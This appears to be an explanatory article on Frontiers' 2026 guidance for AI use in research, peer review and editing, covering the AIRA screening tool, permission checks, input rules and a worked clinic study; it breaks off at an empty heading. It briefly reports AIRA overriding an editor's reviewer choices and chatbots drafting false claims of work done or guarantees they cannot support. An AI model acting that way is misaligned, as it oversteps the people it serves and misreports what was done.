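# Frontiers' 2026 guidance on using AI in research, peer review and editing

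## What Frontiers released in April 2026

On 13 April 2026 the scientific publisher Frontiers released guidance on how researchers, journal editors and peer reviewers can use artificial intelligence. It also called on scientific publishing to match its rules to how people already use AI. The main document is a free web guide, *High-impact AI* (2026), subtitled "a researcher's playbook". The playbook deals mostly with generative AI, which produces text, images or code in response to instructions.

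Frontiers is based in Switzerland and publishes open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. By its own count in *Technology and platforms*, it publishes more than 85,000 manuscripts a year across 222 journals, so its rules on AI apply to many authors, reviewers and editors.

### From manuscript to decision

In peer review, other specialists examine a study before a journal publishes it. At Frontiers, the company's own research integrity team first checks each manuscript for copied text, manipulated images, missing ethics approval and similar problems. An in-house AI system called AIRA does much of this initial checking. According to Frontiers' page on *Research integrity*, the team stops about 32% of manuscripts before any outside editor sees them.

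A manuscript that passes goes to a handling editor, a researcher on the journal's editorial board who runs that paper's review. The *Review guidelines for editors* give the handling editor five days to read it and then invite reviewers, recommend rejection or suggest a better-suited journal. Reviewers fill in a questionnaire and recommend acceptance, minor revision, major revision or rejection. They work separately and cannot read one another's comments. Once at least two reports are complete, the handling editor can open the interactive stage, in which authors answer the reviewers point by point in an online review forum and upload a revised text. Most article types need endorsements from two reviewers, but opinion pieces and a few other short formats need only one. The handling editor then accepts the paper or recommends rejection to the journal section's chief editor.

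Frontiers uses single-anonymized review, in which reviewers know who the authors are but remain anonymous to them. When the interactive stage opens, everyone in the forum can see the reports, still without the reviewers' names. A reviewer who withdraws or recommends rejection can leave reasons that only the handling editor, the chief editors and the editorial office can read. If Frontiers publishes the paper, it lists the names of the handling editor and the reviewers who endorsed the paper on it. Reviewers who withdrew or recommended rejection stay anonymous.

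The manuscript is confidential throughout peer review. Under the *Reviewer guidelines*, a reviewer may not pass it to unauthorized third parties or use its unpublished data or ideas. This old rule now affects chatbot use, because a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot shares it with the company that runs the chatbot.

### AIRA

Frontiers announced AIRA for its review platform on 14 December 2018, more than seven years before the April guidance, according to the Japanese science and technology agency JST (2018). Its first jobs included finding reviewers. *Peer Review of Scholarly Research Gets an AI Boost* (Price, 2020), relaying an IEEE Spectrum article, reported that by late July 2020 Frontiers had run every submission since the beginning of June through AIRA, more than 11,000 of them. The system started with six checks. By September 2025 it had more than 40, according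 to Frontiers' *Getting to know AIRA* (2025). The name once stood for Artificial Intelligence Review Assistant and now covers a family of tools, including AIRA Review Guide, a chat assistant that answers reviewers' questions about a manuscript.

Frontiers' page on *Artificial intelligence* describes AIRA as "developed and maintained entirely in-house". This is hard to reconcile with a *Science news* post from July 2025, in which the company announced that it had added three outside products, Paperpal Preflight, Papermill Alarm and Oversight, to AIRA's screening. All three screen for fraud, including papers from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated papers or places on the author list.

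AIRA also invites potential reviewers. Michael Okun, a neuroscientist at the University of Nottingham, resigned as an associate editor of *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience* in June 2026 over concerns about this automation. Singh Chawla (2026) reported in *Neuroscience journal editor resigns over automation concerns* that AIRA had invited people whom Okun considered unqualified, and that when one of his own candidates accepted, AIRA revoked his remaining invitations. Frederick Fenter, Frontiers' chief executive editor, responded that editors can pause invitations at any stage, acknowledged that this had not been clear in Okun's case, and said the company was reviewing what went wrong. He added that the average time to secure reviewers had fallen by 30% in a year. One other editor at the journal described a similar experience, but several had not had one, so it is hard to tell how common the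 problem is. Fenter also said that a human always makes the decision to accept or reject a paper, but this does not fully address Okun's complaint about who chooses the reviewers advising that human.

### What a language model does, and why it cannot be an author

Most of the guidance concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a passage from the fragments before it. When a user types a prompt, which is an instruction or question, the model computes a probability for each fragment that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. According to a prompting guide from the University of Oxford (2025), the prompt steers the result through thousands of components called attention heads, which identify, for each word,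 the other words in the prompt that matter to it.

A model can write text that fits its context very well but is false, and references are the clearest example. A citation has a rigid form (surnames, year, title, journal, volume), which a model can fill with likely names and a likely title whether or not the article exists. Many current tools search the web before they answer, which reduces the number of invented references, but they can still attach a real article to a claim it does not support. UMass Lowell's advice to researchers lists other sources of error: questions outside the domain of the training data, complex or ambiguous topics, and outdated training data. The output can sound authoritative in all of these cases, so readers cannot rely on tone to find the mistakes.

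Journals refuse to list AI as an author mainly because they want a person to answer for such mistakes. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body whose guidance many journals follow, made this argument in a position statement of 13 February 2023. COPE (2023) holds that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. Because the tool is not a legal entity, it also cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The human authors are responsible for the whole text, including any part a tool produced.

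Frontiers reaches the same result through the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which include agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, accepts that an AI cannot be answerable in COPE's sense but denies that an author has to be. That may be right about the ordinary meaning of "author", but when a reader finds an error in a published paper, an editor still has to be able to write to someone who can produce the data and explain what happened.

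### The announcement and the playbook

Frontiers released the guidance on 13 April 2026, according to its *Science news* list. This was four months after its whitepaper, a survey-based report on AI in research that contains much of the argument for new policy. In the announcement, *Frontiers launches unique AI practical guidance for researchers, editors, and reviewers*, the company presents the guidance as a move away from lists of allowed and forbidden uses. Elena Vicario, its director of research integrity, wants publishers to stop obstructing the adoption of AI and offer "roadmaps" for it. The most concrete part of the guidance is a set of four permission-to-proceed checks, which users must pass before giving AI anything more than low-impact tasks. Frontiers also offers ready-made prompts and templates for tasks such as recording AI use. It says the prompts have been tested, but the announcement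 includes no test results.

Frontiers also claims in the announcement that it brought AI into integrity checks "a decade ago", or about 2016, but AIRA dates from 2018. Either the company means an earlier tool, which it does not name, or it has rounded up.

The playbook has two main parts, both written for researchers. "Foundations" explains how AI works and how researchers stay accountable when using it, and includes a library of prompts to copy. The other part goes through the stages of a research project and suggests prompts for each. In its announcement, Frontiers promises guidance for "every publishing role", and Simone Ragavooloo, a research integrity manager at Frontiers, described the playbook as serving researchers, reviewers and editors. But the playbook's home page has no separate part for reviewers or editors, and Frontiers does not appear to have published a separate guide for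 either group in April. The detailed instructions for reviewers and editors are on pages that were already online. Ragavooloo (2026) also invited libraries to test the playbook and adapt it locally, in *When AI Guidance is Hard to Navigate*, a sponsored post for a European library association.

The April text is version 1.0 of what Frontiers calls a living document. Frontiers promises to revise it at least once a year, with a public changelog, and has set the next review for October 2026.

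Institutions and teachers may share and adapt the playbook for educational purposes, such as a university training course, if they credit Frontiers, link to the original and mark their changes. A company would need to ask permission to build it into a commercial product. These terms are narrower than those for Frontiers' research articles, which carry a Creative Commons licence (CC BY) that permits reuse for any purpose with credit.

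### The six BE WISE principles

The playbook's advice on human oversight rests on six principles, whose initials spell *BE WISE*:

- *Be transparent*: tell editors and readers which AI tools you used, for what task and at what stage.
- *Ensure accountability*: a human answers for the decision, the disclosure and the consequences.
- *Work with the right tools*: choose a tool that suits the task.
- *Inform yourself*: keep up with changes in the tools and with the policies of journals, funders and your institution.
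- *Stay traceable*: keep dated records of prompts, models and versions, so that someone else can follow what you did.
- *Embed equity*: check whether a tool or its output works less well for some languages, regions or groups.

The fifth principle, S, is "Safeguard integrity" in the announcement but "Stay traceable" in the playbook. The playbook's version is more useful because it depends on whether a researcher has the records, while "Safeguard integrity" is broad enough to cover the other five principles.

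Most of the pages on single principles combine a short rationale with a list of practices, and several add prompts to copy. The prompt on the equity page asks the AI tool to list the populations for which an answer may work poorly, identify assumptions that come from Western or English-language settings, and suggest two quick tests for bias. A note underneath warns that the tool may have the same biases, so the researcher should treat the result as a starting point and consult colleagues from other backgrounds. Frontiers also gives an example of a prompt to avoid, which asks the tool to confirm that an output is unbiased and to guarantee that it works equally well for everyone. A model may well give that guarantee even though it has no way to establish that it is true.

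### Advice and binding rules

The playbook is advice, and Frontiers tells readers to consult its policies alongside it. Those policies contain the rules that authors, reviewers and editors must follow. The main rules are in the AI section of *Editorial policies and publication ethics*, which bars AI from authorship, requires authors to acknowledge content they produced or edited with generative AI, and forbids editors and reviewers to upload manuscript content to tools outside Frontiers' own platform. Two pages titled *AIRA Review Guide*, one for reviewers and one for handling editors, add detail.

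| Document | Audience | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *High-impact AI* | Researchers | Advice | April 2026 |
| *Editorial policies and publication ethics* | Authors, reviewers, editors | Rules | Online by November 2025 |
| *AIRA Review Guide* (reviewers) | Reviewers | Rules | Online by January 2026 |
| *AIRA Review Guide* (handling editors) | Handling editors | Rules | Online by February 2026 |
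| *Reviewer guidelines* | Reviewers | Rules | Online by May 2026 |

The playbook advises researchers to disclose even minor or experimental uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot for ten possible titles and rejecting them all. The policy as it stood in November 2025 covers written or visual content that AI produced or edited. A researcher who writes her own title after rejecting the chatbot's has no such content in her manuscript, so leaving the chatbot out of her acknowledgments goes against the advice but doesn't break a rule. If she reviews someone else's paper and pastes its methods section into the same chatbot, she breaks a rule even if she carefully records and discloses it.

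Frontiers' rules are not always consistent. Its reviewer guidelines give reviewers ten days for a first report, while its editor guidelines give them seven, probably because Frontiers updated only one of the pages. Frontiers has kept its ban on sharing manuscripts, which was in its policies before the April release and was still in the reviewer guidelines in May, after Frontiers had called for publishing policy to evolve.

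## Deciding whether AI may be used, with which tool and on what material

Under Frontiers' guidance, researchers must answer yes to four permission-to-proceed checks before using AI for anything beyond low-impact tasks. *Frontiers launches unique AI practical guidance for researchers, editors, and reviewers* lists the checks as impact and oversight, policies and governance, permitted inputs, and verification. Frontiers wants users to repeat them "at every key point", so permission for one task does not carry over to the next. If any answer is no, users should keep to low-impact tasks or not use AI.

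### The four checks

The announcement names the checks but does not spell out what counts as a yes. Read alongside the playbook's pages on the BE WISE principles, they come to roughly this:

- *Impact and oversight*: what would happen if the output were wrong, and will a competent person examine it and answer for it? Frontiers rejects "passive supervision" in *BE WISE*, so it is not enough for someone to put their name to the result afterwards.
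- *Policies and governance*: does everyone with authority over the work allow this use? *Inform yourself* tells researchers to consult COPE, the journal, their institution or ethics board, their funder and the tool's own pages on data use. It adds reporting guidelines for the field, such as STROBE, which covers observational studies in medicine. For a yes, the researcher has read the current rules and found none that forbids what she plans.
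- *Permitted inputs*: may this material go into this tool? Frontiers has a separate rule for this, based on whether it would be a problem if the material became public.
- *Verification*: can the researcher find out whether the output is right, with the skills and time she has? She needs a method in mind before she starts.

Falling back to low-impact tasks makes sense when the problem is the task's impact or the difficulty of checking the output. A researcher who cannot check a statistical model can still ask for synonyms for an overused word, because a bad suggestion would do no harm. The fallback does not help when the problem is the material. If she pastes a patient's letter into a public chatbot to correct the spelling, the company that runs the chatbot receives the same letter as if she had asked for a diagnosis. The fallback does not help much with policies either, since a hospital that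 bans a tool usually bans it for spelling too. In these cases she has to change the tool or the material, or do the work herself.

Frontiers uses the term "low-impact" both in the announcement and in *Work with the right tools*, the playbook's page on choosing a tool, but defines it in neither. Researchers could easily disagree about whether language editing qualifies. One might consider it cosmetic, while another might worry that a tool will change "was associated with" to "reduced", turning a correlation into a causal claim. A workable definition would be a task where an error would do little harm and the user would notice it before anyone relied on the output. Finding synonyms would qualify, but editing an abstract would not, because readers rely on abstracts and a changed verb is easy to miss.

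### Six questions about the tool

The checks are about a particular task. *Work with the right tools* adds six questions about the tool itself, because it recommends that researchers assess AI before use, as they would any other research instrument. If the answers are unclear or unavailable, researchers should treat the tool as high-risk and either limit it to low-impact tasks or pick another.

| Question | What to look for | Warning sign |
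|---|---|---|
| What is the tool trained to do? | A clear account of its purpose, functions and limits | Vague or sweeping claims |
| Where does its training data come from? | A statement that the sources are licensed, public or proprietary | No disclosure |
| How does it protect my data? | A policy that the provider does not store, reuse or train on what users enter | Unclear safeguards |
| Can I trace and verify its outputs? | Citations, links and version numbers | Results that nobody can check |
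| Who is accountable if something goes wrong? | Contact details, audit statements or named developers | Missing information, or concerns about the tool |
| What can I share with it? | The input rule in the next table | Material that should not become public |

The question about purpose suits specialised tools better than chatbots. A reference checker has one job, and its maker can say where it fails. Frontiers warns against claims such as "improves any text", but companies market general-purpose chatbots as help with almost anything, so a researcher who applied the warning strictly would have to reject most of them. She would do better to ask whether the provider has published anything about how well the model does her own task, such as writing statistical code or editing Portuguese.

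The question about training data is harder to apply because many leading providers disclose little. A researcher who requires a real account of the sources will have to treat nearly all of the best-known models as high-risk and use them only for low-impact tasks, and she cannot use the label to choose among them. Frontiers' wording can also be read more leniently, as requiring the provider only to disclose whether the data came from licensed, public or proprietary collections. A provider could meet that requirement with a single sentence naming all three, but this would not help her judge the risks of bias, copyright infringement and misinformation, which Frontiers gives as the reason for asking.

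Researchers will probably follow only the lenient reading, and it does limited harm if they also check the output. A researcher can test whether a model's code runs correctly without knowing what text the developer trained it on. Bias is a more serious problem, since she may not notice that a literature summary leaves out research from whole regions. An undisclosed training set is a good reason for caution in that kind of task.

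Frontiers tells researchers to look for a statement that an AI tool's provider does not store, reuse or train on user inputs. Taken literally, this rules out any chatbot with a saved chat history, because the provider has to store the conversation for the user to reopen it. A researcher would do better to ask separately how long the company keeps her text, whether its staff can read it and whether it trains models on it, since a company that promises not to train on her text may still keep it or let staff read it.

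The answers can also depend on the account, because a company may offer the same model to individuals and organisations on different terms. Frontiers advises most caution with free and consumer versions. The researcher therefore needs to check the terms for the account she is signed in to, since her university's contract does not protect a manuscript that she pastes into a personal account.

A researcher can check a factual claim by following a link to its source, but an edited sentence has no source, so she can only compare it with the original. Frontiers also says that safe tools let users "see or reproduce" how the tool arrived at a result. Reproducing a chatbot's answer exactly is often impossible, because the model may select different words each time it runs. Under the more realistic standard in *Stay traceable*, the researcher documents her work clearly enough for someone else to understand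 what she did, why, and what she verified.

The accountability question is about the tool's provider. A good answer does not transfer any responsibility for the paper to the provider. A support address is useful when a tool leaks data or stops working.

### What may go into the tool

For the last of the six questions, Frontiers gives a rule with three rows:

| Would it be a problem if this content became public? | What to do |
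|---|---|
| Yes | Do not upload it. Use a tool that runs locally, or no AI |
| Maybe, or the content is unpublished | Sanitise it, and use only enterprise or private tools |
| No, or it is already public | General AI tools are acceptable |

A local tool runs on the researcher's or institution's own machines, so the text never reaches an outside company. An enterprise tool usually runs on the provider's computers, but under a contract with the institution. For general-purpose cloud tools, Frontiers tells researchers to assume that the provider could store what they type, review it or use it to improve the system. They may drop that assumption only if they have checked the provider's current policy themselves and it clearly rules this out.

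This is probably the most useful rule in the playbook, because anyone can answer the question without legal training and it comes before a researcher sends text to a company. Once she has sent the text, she cannot be sure of recovering it.

The table lists unpublished manuscripts in the middle row, but some belong in the top row because early exposure could do serious harm. An author who plans to post a preprint next week has little to lose, while one who is about to file a patent could lose the patent and should use the top row.

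Frontiers does not define "sanitise" on this page. Removing names is often not enough, because a patient's age, rare diagnosis and date of admission may identify them to a neighbour or colleague. Free text is riskier still, because people mention relatives, employers and places. A sensible approach is to sanitise the material and then ask again whether publishing what remains would be a problem. If it would, the material stays in the top row.

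The rule also leaves out reasons for not sharing material that are unrelated to secrecy. A hospital may have no right to pass patient data to an AI company, even one that would keep everything secret, because the patients did not consent or the law does not allow it. A library's licence may forbid users to upload a journal article that anyone can buy. The policies check has to cover these cases and peer review. The middle row would seem to let a reviewer put a sanitised manuscript into an enterprise tool, but Frontiers forbids reviewers to use any external tool on manuscripts.

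A researcher cannot leave the legal part of this decision to the AI tool. In *Be transparent*, Frontiers gives the example of a prompt that asks a model to write a disclosure that guarantees compliance with journal policy and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Frontiers calls the prompt unsafe because compliance is a legal conclusion that a human has to verify.

### Asking the tool about itself

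*Work with the right tools* also provides a prompt for what it calls a governance check. The user pastes it in before starting work. It asks the tool for:

- its purpose and main limitations for the task
- the exact name and version of the model
- how the provider handles the conversation, with links to the policy
- whether it can give citations and steps that the user can reproduce
- who is accountable for it, with links to support or audit information.

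The prompt also instructs the tool to write "Unknown" when it cannot verify an answer, and to name the official page the user should check.

A model is a poor source for several of these answers. Its developer assembled most of the training text before the model existed, so that text contains more about earlier versions than about the current one. The model may well give the right name and version if the developer supplies them in hidden instructions or lets it search the web. But it does not normally have access to the user's contract or privacy settings, so it may describe a company's standard terms correctly and still be wrong about the user's account. It can also produce a policy link that looks real but leads nowhere, for the same reason it can invent references.

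The instruction to write "Unknown" only partly helps, since a model can give a wrong version number as fluently as a right one. In a note under the prompt, Frontiers tells users to treat the tool's self-assessment as "a starting point, not a verification", and to confirm the answers on data handling and accountability in the provider's official documentation.

That warning is correct, but it removes most of the reason for using the prompt. If the researcher has to read the provider's pages anyway, she could skip the chatbot's version. The prompt works better as a form that she fills in herself, and she could reuse the completed form until the provider changes the model or the terms.

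*Stay traceable* contains a prompt with a similar weakness. Researchers use it at the end of a session to have the tool record whether their data were public, unpublished, confidential or personal, and add any privacy cautions. By then they have already shared the data. The four labels are clear and practical, but they would be more useful if researchers applied them to their files before opening the tool.

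### A worked case: 312 clinic patients

Suppose a researcher at a hospital clinic has studied 312 patients to see whether those who received text-message reminders missed fewer appointments. The study is unpublished, and she plans to submit it to a Frontiers journal. She has a draft abstract, a spreadsheet with each patient's age, diagnosis, visit dates and missed appointments, and a file of patients' written comments about the clinic. She wants AI to polish the abstract, write the analysis code and summarise the comments.

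She has three tools to choose from: a free public chatbot, an assistant that the hospital provides under an enterprise contract, and a smaller model that runs on the hospital's own server. The hospital and her funder both allow AI for writing and coding, but have no general rule on patient comments. Her answers might look like this:

| Check | Polish the abstract | Write the analysis code | Summarise the comments |
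|---|---|---|---|
| Impact and oversight | Yes, if she approves each change | Yes, if someone who knows the statistics takes charge | Yes, if she decides what the comments show |
| Policies and governance | Yes, with an acknowledgment in the paper | Yes | Not until the ethics board agrees |
| Permitted inputs | Enterprise assistant | Enterprise assistant, without patient data | Hospital server only |
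| Verification | Yes, by comparing the two versions | Only if she or a colleague can test the code | Only if someone reads the comments too |

The abstract is the easiest. It contains totals and percentages instead of individual records, so it belongs in the middle row of the input rule. She removes the clinic's name and a sentence about a subgroup of two patients, then uses the enterprise assistant. The public chatbot would be wrong even for a small edit. If she had already posted the abstract as a preprint, she could use the chatbot under the input rule.

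She could start the session with a prompt from *Stay traceable* that limits the tool to named tasks and forbids generating results, interpreting findings or inventing methods. This makes unwanted changes less likely but does not prevent them. For example, the assistant might change "patients who received reminders missed fewer appointments" to "reminders reduced missed appointments". If the clinic did not assign reminders at random, the patients who signed up for them may already have been more organised, and the new sentence would overstate her finding. She has to compare the versions line by line, and her knowledge of the study equips her to do so.

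For the code, she can avoid almost all of the privacy problem by giving the assistant only the column names, the type of data in each column and the analysis she wants. She can add a few invented rows to show the format. The assistant can write the regression code without the 312 records, and she can then run it on the hospital's computers. If she asks only a generic question about a standard method and includes nothing about her study, even the public chatbot passes the inputs check.

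She could still expose the records in two ways. Some tools can run code themselves and let users upload a spreadsheet, which is quicker than describing it. Error messages may also include values from the row that caused the problem, and people tend to paste the whole message into the chat. She needs to read the message first and replace any real values.

The larger risk is that the code could run without an error message and still give the wrong answer. It might count cancelled appointments as missed ones, or drop every patient whose age is blank. Such an error would affect the main result and all the conclusions drawn from it. If neither she nor a colleague can read the code and test it on data with a known answer, the task fails the verification check. In that case she should find a statistician instead, because writing the code is not a low-impact task.

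The comments are the hardest case. A patient might write that she missed her appointment because her son was in court, or name the nurse who was rude to her. Publication would harm people, so the file belongs in the top row. Sanitising it would require a close reading of every comment, which might still miss a detail that someone else would recognise. So the hospital's own server is the only one of the three tools that fits the rule.

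Even if she uses that server, she still has to check the policies. The patients may have written their comments to improve the clinic, without knowing that anyone would use them for research or process them with AI. She has to ask the ethics board, and if it refuses, she can't go ahead, however secure the server is.

Checking the summary also reduces the time it saves her. Someone has to read the comments to find out whether it misses a rare but serious complaint. Reading up to a few hundred short comments may take a day, and she could then write the summary herself. AI might still help her sort the comments by theme, but it would save much less time than she expected.

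### Who checks the answers

In each case, the person who answers the checks is the one who wants to use the tool, and the announcement doesn't require her to show anyone her answers. A researcher in a hurry can decide that her abstract is low-impact, that her comments are clean enough, and that she will verify the code later. The checks will do little to stop someone who has already decided to use the tool. They are most likely to help people who want to behave well but haven't thought about, say, where the text they enter goes.

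Frontiers' survey suggests that the policies check will be the weakest in practice. Ragavooloo reports that, when asked how they ensure best practice with AI, only 16% of respondents said they used publishers' policy pages. More relied on training materials they worked through alone (35%), their institution's advice (31%) or comments from colleagues and co-authors (30%). Another 18% said they took no action. Some respondents may read a journal's rules only when they submit a paper, so 16% probably understates how many ever see them. But by then it is too late for this check, because they have already chosen the tool and shared the material.

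Around one in five respondents also named missing guidance or unclear rules as a barrier to responsible use. They may find the check hard to answer honestly, because a researcher whose hospital has no AI policy has found no rule against her plan but has no permission for it either. It is safer to ask someone, as with the ethics board in the example, and to treat silence as a no for anything in the top row of the input rule.

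Training may make the rules easier to find. Ragavooloo says the share of university participants who knew where to find guidance on responsible AI rose from 33.3% to 83.3% after a Frontiers seminar. She acknowledges that the sample was small, and the percentages would fit a group of six people. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so we can't tell from the result whether any of them later checked a policy before using a tool.

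A research group could strengthen self-certification with little extra work. The researcher would write down her four answers, with the date and the name of the tool, and a co-author would read them before she uploads anything. In the clinic study, a colleague who asked "which server?" and "did the ethics board reply?" would catch the most damaging mistakes.

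## Using AI in research and writing, and checking what it produces

Once a task passes the four permission-to-proceed checks, the researcher still has to decide how much of it to give to AI and how to test the result. In *How to use AI across the research cycle*, Frontiers introduces the playbook's advice on research stages by calling AI a potential partner at every stage, and says its value depends on how, when and how far people use it. The accountability principle in *BE WISE* limits that use by requiring a person to answer for the result.

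Holding someone accountable for an error means little if they could not have noticed it. The Hastings Center, a US bioethics institute, has publicized an essay in its journal about a possible "responsibility gap", in which heavy reliance on AI leaves no person clearly responsible for the harm that errors cause. A journal article's authors are formally responsible for it, but a practical gap remains when none of them could have spotted the mistake. In the study of 312 clinic patients and text-message reminders, the researcher can close this gap by naming one competent person to be responsible for each output, perhaps herself for the abstract and a statistician for the code.

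The essay also raises the concern that automating routine work will erode skills and weaken the training of young scientists. This would make AI output harder to check, because a doctoral student who has never written a regression will struggle to tell whether the tool's version is right.

### Research questions and reading

AI is fairly safe for brainstorming, because nobody relies on a question until someone has studied it. According to *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle*, a list of possible questions can help a researcher who has only a general area of interest, but they are rarely usable as they stand. A chatbot might suggest testing whether reminders work better for patients who live far away, even though the clinic's spreadsheet has no addresses. The researcher has to find out whether the data exist, whether someone has already answered the question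 and whether the answer would matter.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, sorts AI uses by how closely editors and reviewers should examine them. Brainstorming and literature discovery, which includes AI summaries of papers, get no scrutiny. Study design gets moderate scrutiny because methods determine whether others can reproduce the work.

The rating for literature discovery seems too lenient. The Scholarly Kitchen compares the risk with that of an advanced search tool, which is fair for software that only lists papers, but an AI summary can also misreport what a paper found. A claim such as "no previous study has tested reminders in this kind of clinic" also depends entirely on the search. Editors can't easily repeat that search, so the author has to be careful with it.

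To check a summary against its source, a researcher needs to find the passage that supports each claim. This catches additions and exaggerations but not omissions, so she also needs to note the paper's main result and most serious limitation and see whether the summary includes both. It helps to make these notes before reading the summary, which might otherwise influence what she considers important.

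Her own question can also introduce an error. The teaching notes *AI-Assisted Literature Work* start with questions about a single paper, where the user has to check the question's premise. If she asks why reminders worked better for older patients, the model may offer three plausible reasons even though the paper never compared age groups. She could test a tool by asking about a comparison she knows is absent. If it explains a result the paper doesn't contain, it is a poor choice for papers she hasn't read.

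As the user delegates more, the notes move on to checking claims against sources, and then to auditing the details of each reference.

### References

Invented references have passed peer review even in machine learning, where authors and reviewers know the problem well. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, checked the citations in the 4,841 papers accepted for the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference. In January 2026 it reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers, roughly 1% of the total. Its software flagged references that it could not match to anything online, and people then checked them. GPTZero profits from concern about fake references, but it counted only those it could confirm, so the true number may be higher.

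The rate of fabricated references depends on the subject. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models*, Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews and checked all 176 references. They could not trace 35 of them (20%) to any real publication. The share was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which have much smaller literatures. Nearly half of the real references contained errors. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these percentages are a poor guide to current tools. The difference between topics is more likely to persist, and it fits the University of Oxford's warning that models invent more on niche subjects, which it says include most of its researchers' work.

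The check itself is simple but slow:

1. Search for the title in a library database, or look up the DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles carry.
2. Compare the authors, title, journal and year, because an invented reference may carry the DOI of an unrelated paper.
3. Find the passage that supports the claim, and make sure it reports the paper's own result instead of somebody else's.
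4. Look for a retraction or correction.

Software can do most of the first two steps, and many tools that search the web now get them right. The third is harder to automate reliably. For example, the assistant might write that text messages reduce missed appointments and cite a real trial in which receptionists phoned patients. Any check that the reference exists would succeed, but the trial provides no evidence about text messages.

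Checking 40 references at five minutes each takes more than three hours, which is a good reason for the researcher to choose her references herself and use AI only to find candidates. She has to read the ones she keeps anyway.

### Analysis and code

The playbook is most specific about analysis. In *High-impact AI in analysis, code and statistics*, Frontiers recommends using AI to strengthen testing as well as to write code. AI can suggest robustness checks and produce starter code for a workflow that others can rerun and that keeps a history of changes. Frontiers advises researchers to treat this output as a draft, confirm that the method's assumptions hold, and get a second person's opinion on key decisions.

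A negative control, one of the suggested robustness checks, would be very useful in the clinic study. The researcher looks for an effect where there should be none, for example by comparing the two groups' missed appointments in the year before the reminders began. If the patients who later received reminders were already missing fewer, the groups differed from the start and the reminders may have done nothing. In a sensitivity analysis, she would change a debatable choice, such as how to treat cancelled appointments, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

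Frontiers also supplies a prompt for finding "silent failure" risks, which are mistakes that produce no error message. The user pastes in a general description of the planned analysis, and the tool explains why each risk matters, how to detect it and how to reduce it. The prompt lists five kinds of risk, all of which could occur in the clinic study:

| Risk | Example | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
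| Data leakage | A model that predicts missed appointments uses a "rebooked" column, which staff fill in afterwards | Remove all columns that staff complete after the appointment, then rerun |
| Multiple testing | She compares 20 subgroups and reports the one with a striking result | Count the comparisons and correct for them |
| Wrong model | The code treats five appointments by one patient as five separate people | Group the appointments by patient and compare the uncertainty |
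| Overfitting | She chooses predictors using the same patients on whom she tests the model | Test it on patients she set aside at the start |
| Missing data | The code drops everyone whose age is blank | Compare the number of patients before and after |

It is easy to underestimate how much multiple testing raises the chance of a false positive. If reminders have no effect and she runs 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

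Frontiers sensibly warns that the tool answers this prompt with generic risks for that type of analysis and can't detect an actual leak in data it hasn't been given, so the researcher has to write and run code that tests for each risk. The prompt also asks for remedies that she can preregister (record in a dated plan before the analysis), which works only if she uses the prompt before seeing the results.

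For calculations, Frontiers recommends a tool that can run code rather than one that only generates text, which may just predict plausible digits. The hospital's enterprise assistant can run code on invented rows instead of the patient records.

She can also use those invented rows as the "known/simple cases" on which Frontiers wants researchers to test code. Suppose she makes up six patients with two appointments each. The three who received reminders missed one of their six appointments, and the other three missed three of their six. She then changes one attended appointment in the reminder group to "cancelled" and deletes the age of one patient in the other group.

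She has decided to leave out cancelled appointments, so the correct rate for the reminder group is one in five, or 20%. If the code gives 33%, it counted the cancellation as a missed appointment. If it gives 17%, it counted the cancellation as attended. If the other group now has four appointments instead of six, the code dropped the patient without an age. This check takes a few minutes and catches the two errors most likely to spoil her main result.

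Frontiers also recommends checking calculations by hand on a subset of the data. If the code mishandles 10% of the 312 records, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one mishandled record. If it mishandles only three records, the chance falls to about 18%. Because a random sample is likely to miss rare errors, she should also include some unusual records on purpose, such as the patient with the most appointments.

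If no colleague can review a key decision, Frontiers suggests two independent cross-checks, such as using a different method or tool, or reproducing part of the result from scratch. Two chatbots may not be independent, because their developers trained them on much of the same text and they may share a misunderstanding. Asking the same chatbot again is an even weaker check. An established statistics package or a calculation on paper is a better test.

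Many errors start before anyone writes code. The World Bank's *Methods* sets out eight steps for AI-assisted analysis, with coding sixth: objective, inputs and outputs, data dictionary, external metadata, checkpoint, iterative coding, independent verification and documentation. The data dictionary explains what each column and code means, such as "C" for "cancelled", so the assistant would not have to guess.

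### Writing and revising

*AI-Assisted Writing and Research Communication*, from MIDAS, a data science institute at the University of Michigan, warns that a researcher who gives an AI tool a vague prompt and pastes the result into her manuscript risks factual errors, invented references and prose that doesn't sound like her. MIDAS recommends that she use the tool to support her own thinking, for example to find another way of framing a topic. Oxford similarly advises people to ask for outlines and rewrites instead of facts they can't verify. For quick tasks, it suggests a prompt that states the model's role, the context and the task.

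A researcher can find out how a tool treats her prose by testing it on work she knows well. A contributor to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, tried this with GPT-4. The contributor dictated material from an almost ten-year-old paper and had the model turn the transcript into a results paragraph. Because the paper was the contributor's own, any inaccuracy or exaggeration would be easier to spot. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but the method still works. Its weakness is that a published paper may be in the model's training data, so the tool may do better on it than on new work.

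When the text is the researcher's own, she can use tracked changes to compare her original with the AI-edited version. Verbs, numbers, negatives and words such as "may" deserve the most attention. The University of Huddersfield's *AI in Research*, a table of risks across the research process, lists "over smoothing" as a danger of AI-assisted writing. An awkward qualification in a results section is often there for a reason, and an AI tool may remove it to make the prose more fluent.

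Huddersfield also covers replies to peer reviewers, which can be persuasive but inaccurate when a chatbot drafts them. The chatbot may well write "we have added a sensitivity analysis" because authors' replies usually contain sentences like that. If nobody ran the analysis, the authors have misled the reviewer. They can prevent this by giving a page and line number in the revised manuscript for every change they claim. Huddersfield also recommends checking that press releases and other summaries are consistent with the published record.

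### Long conversations

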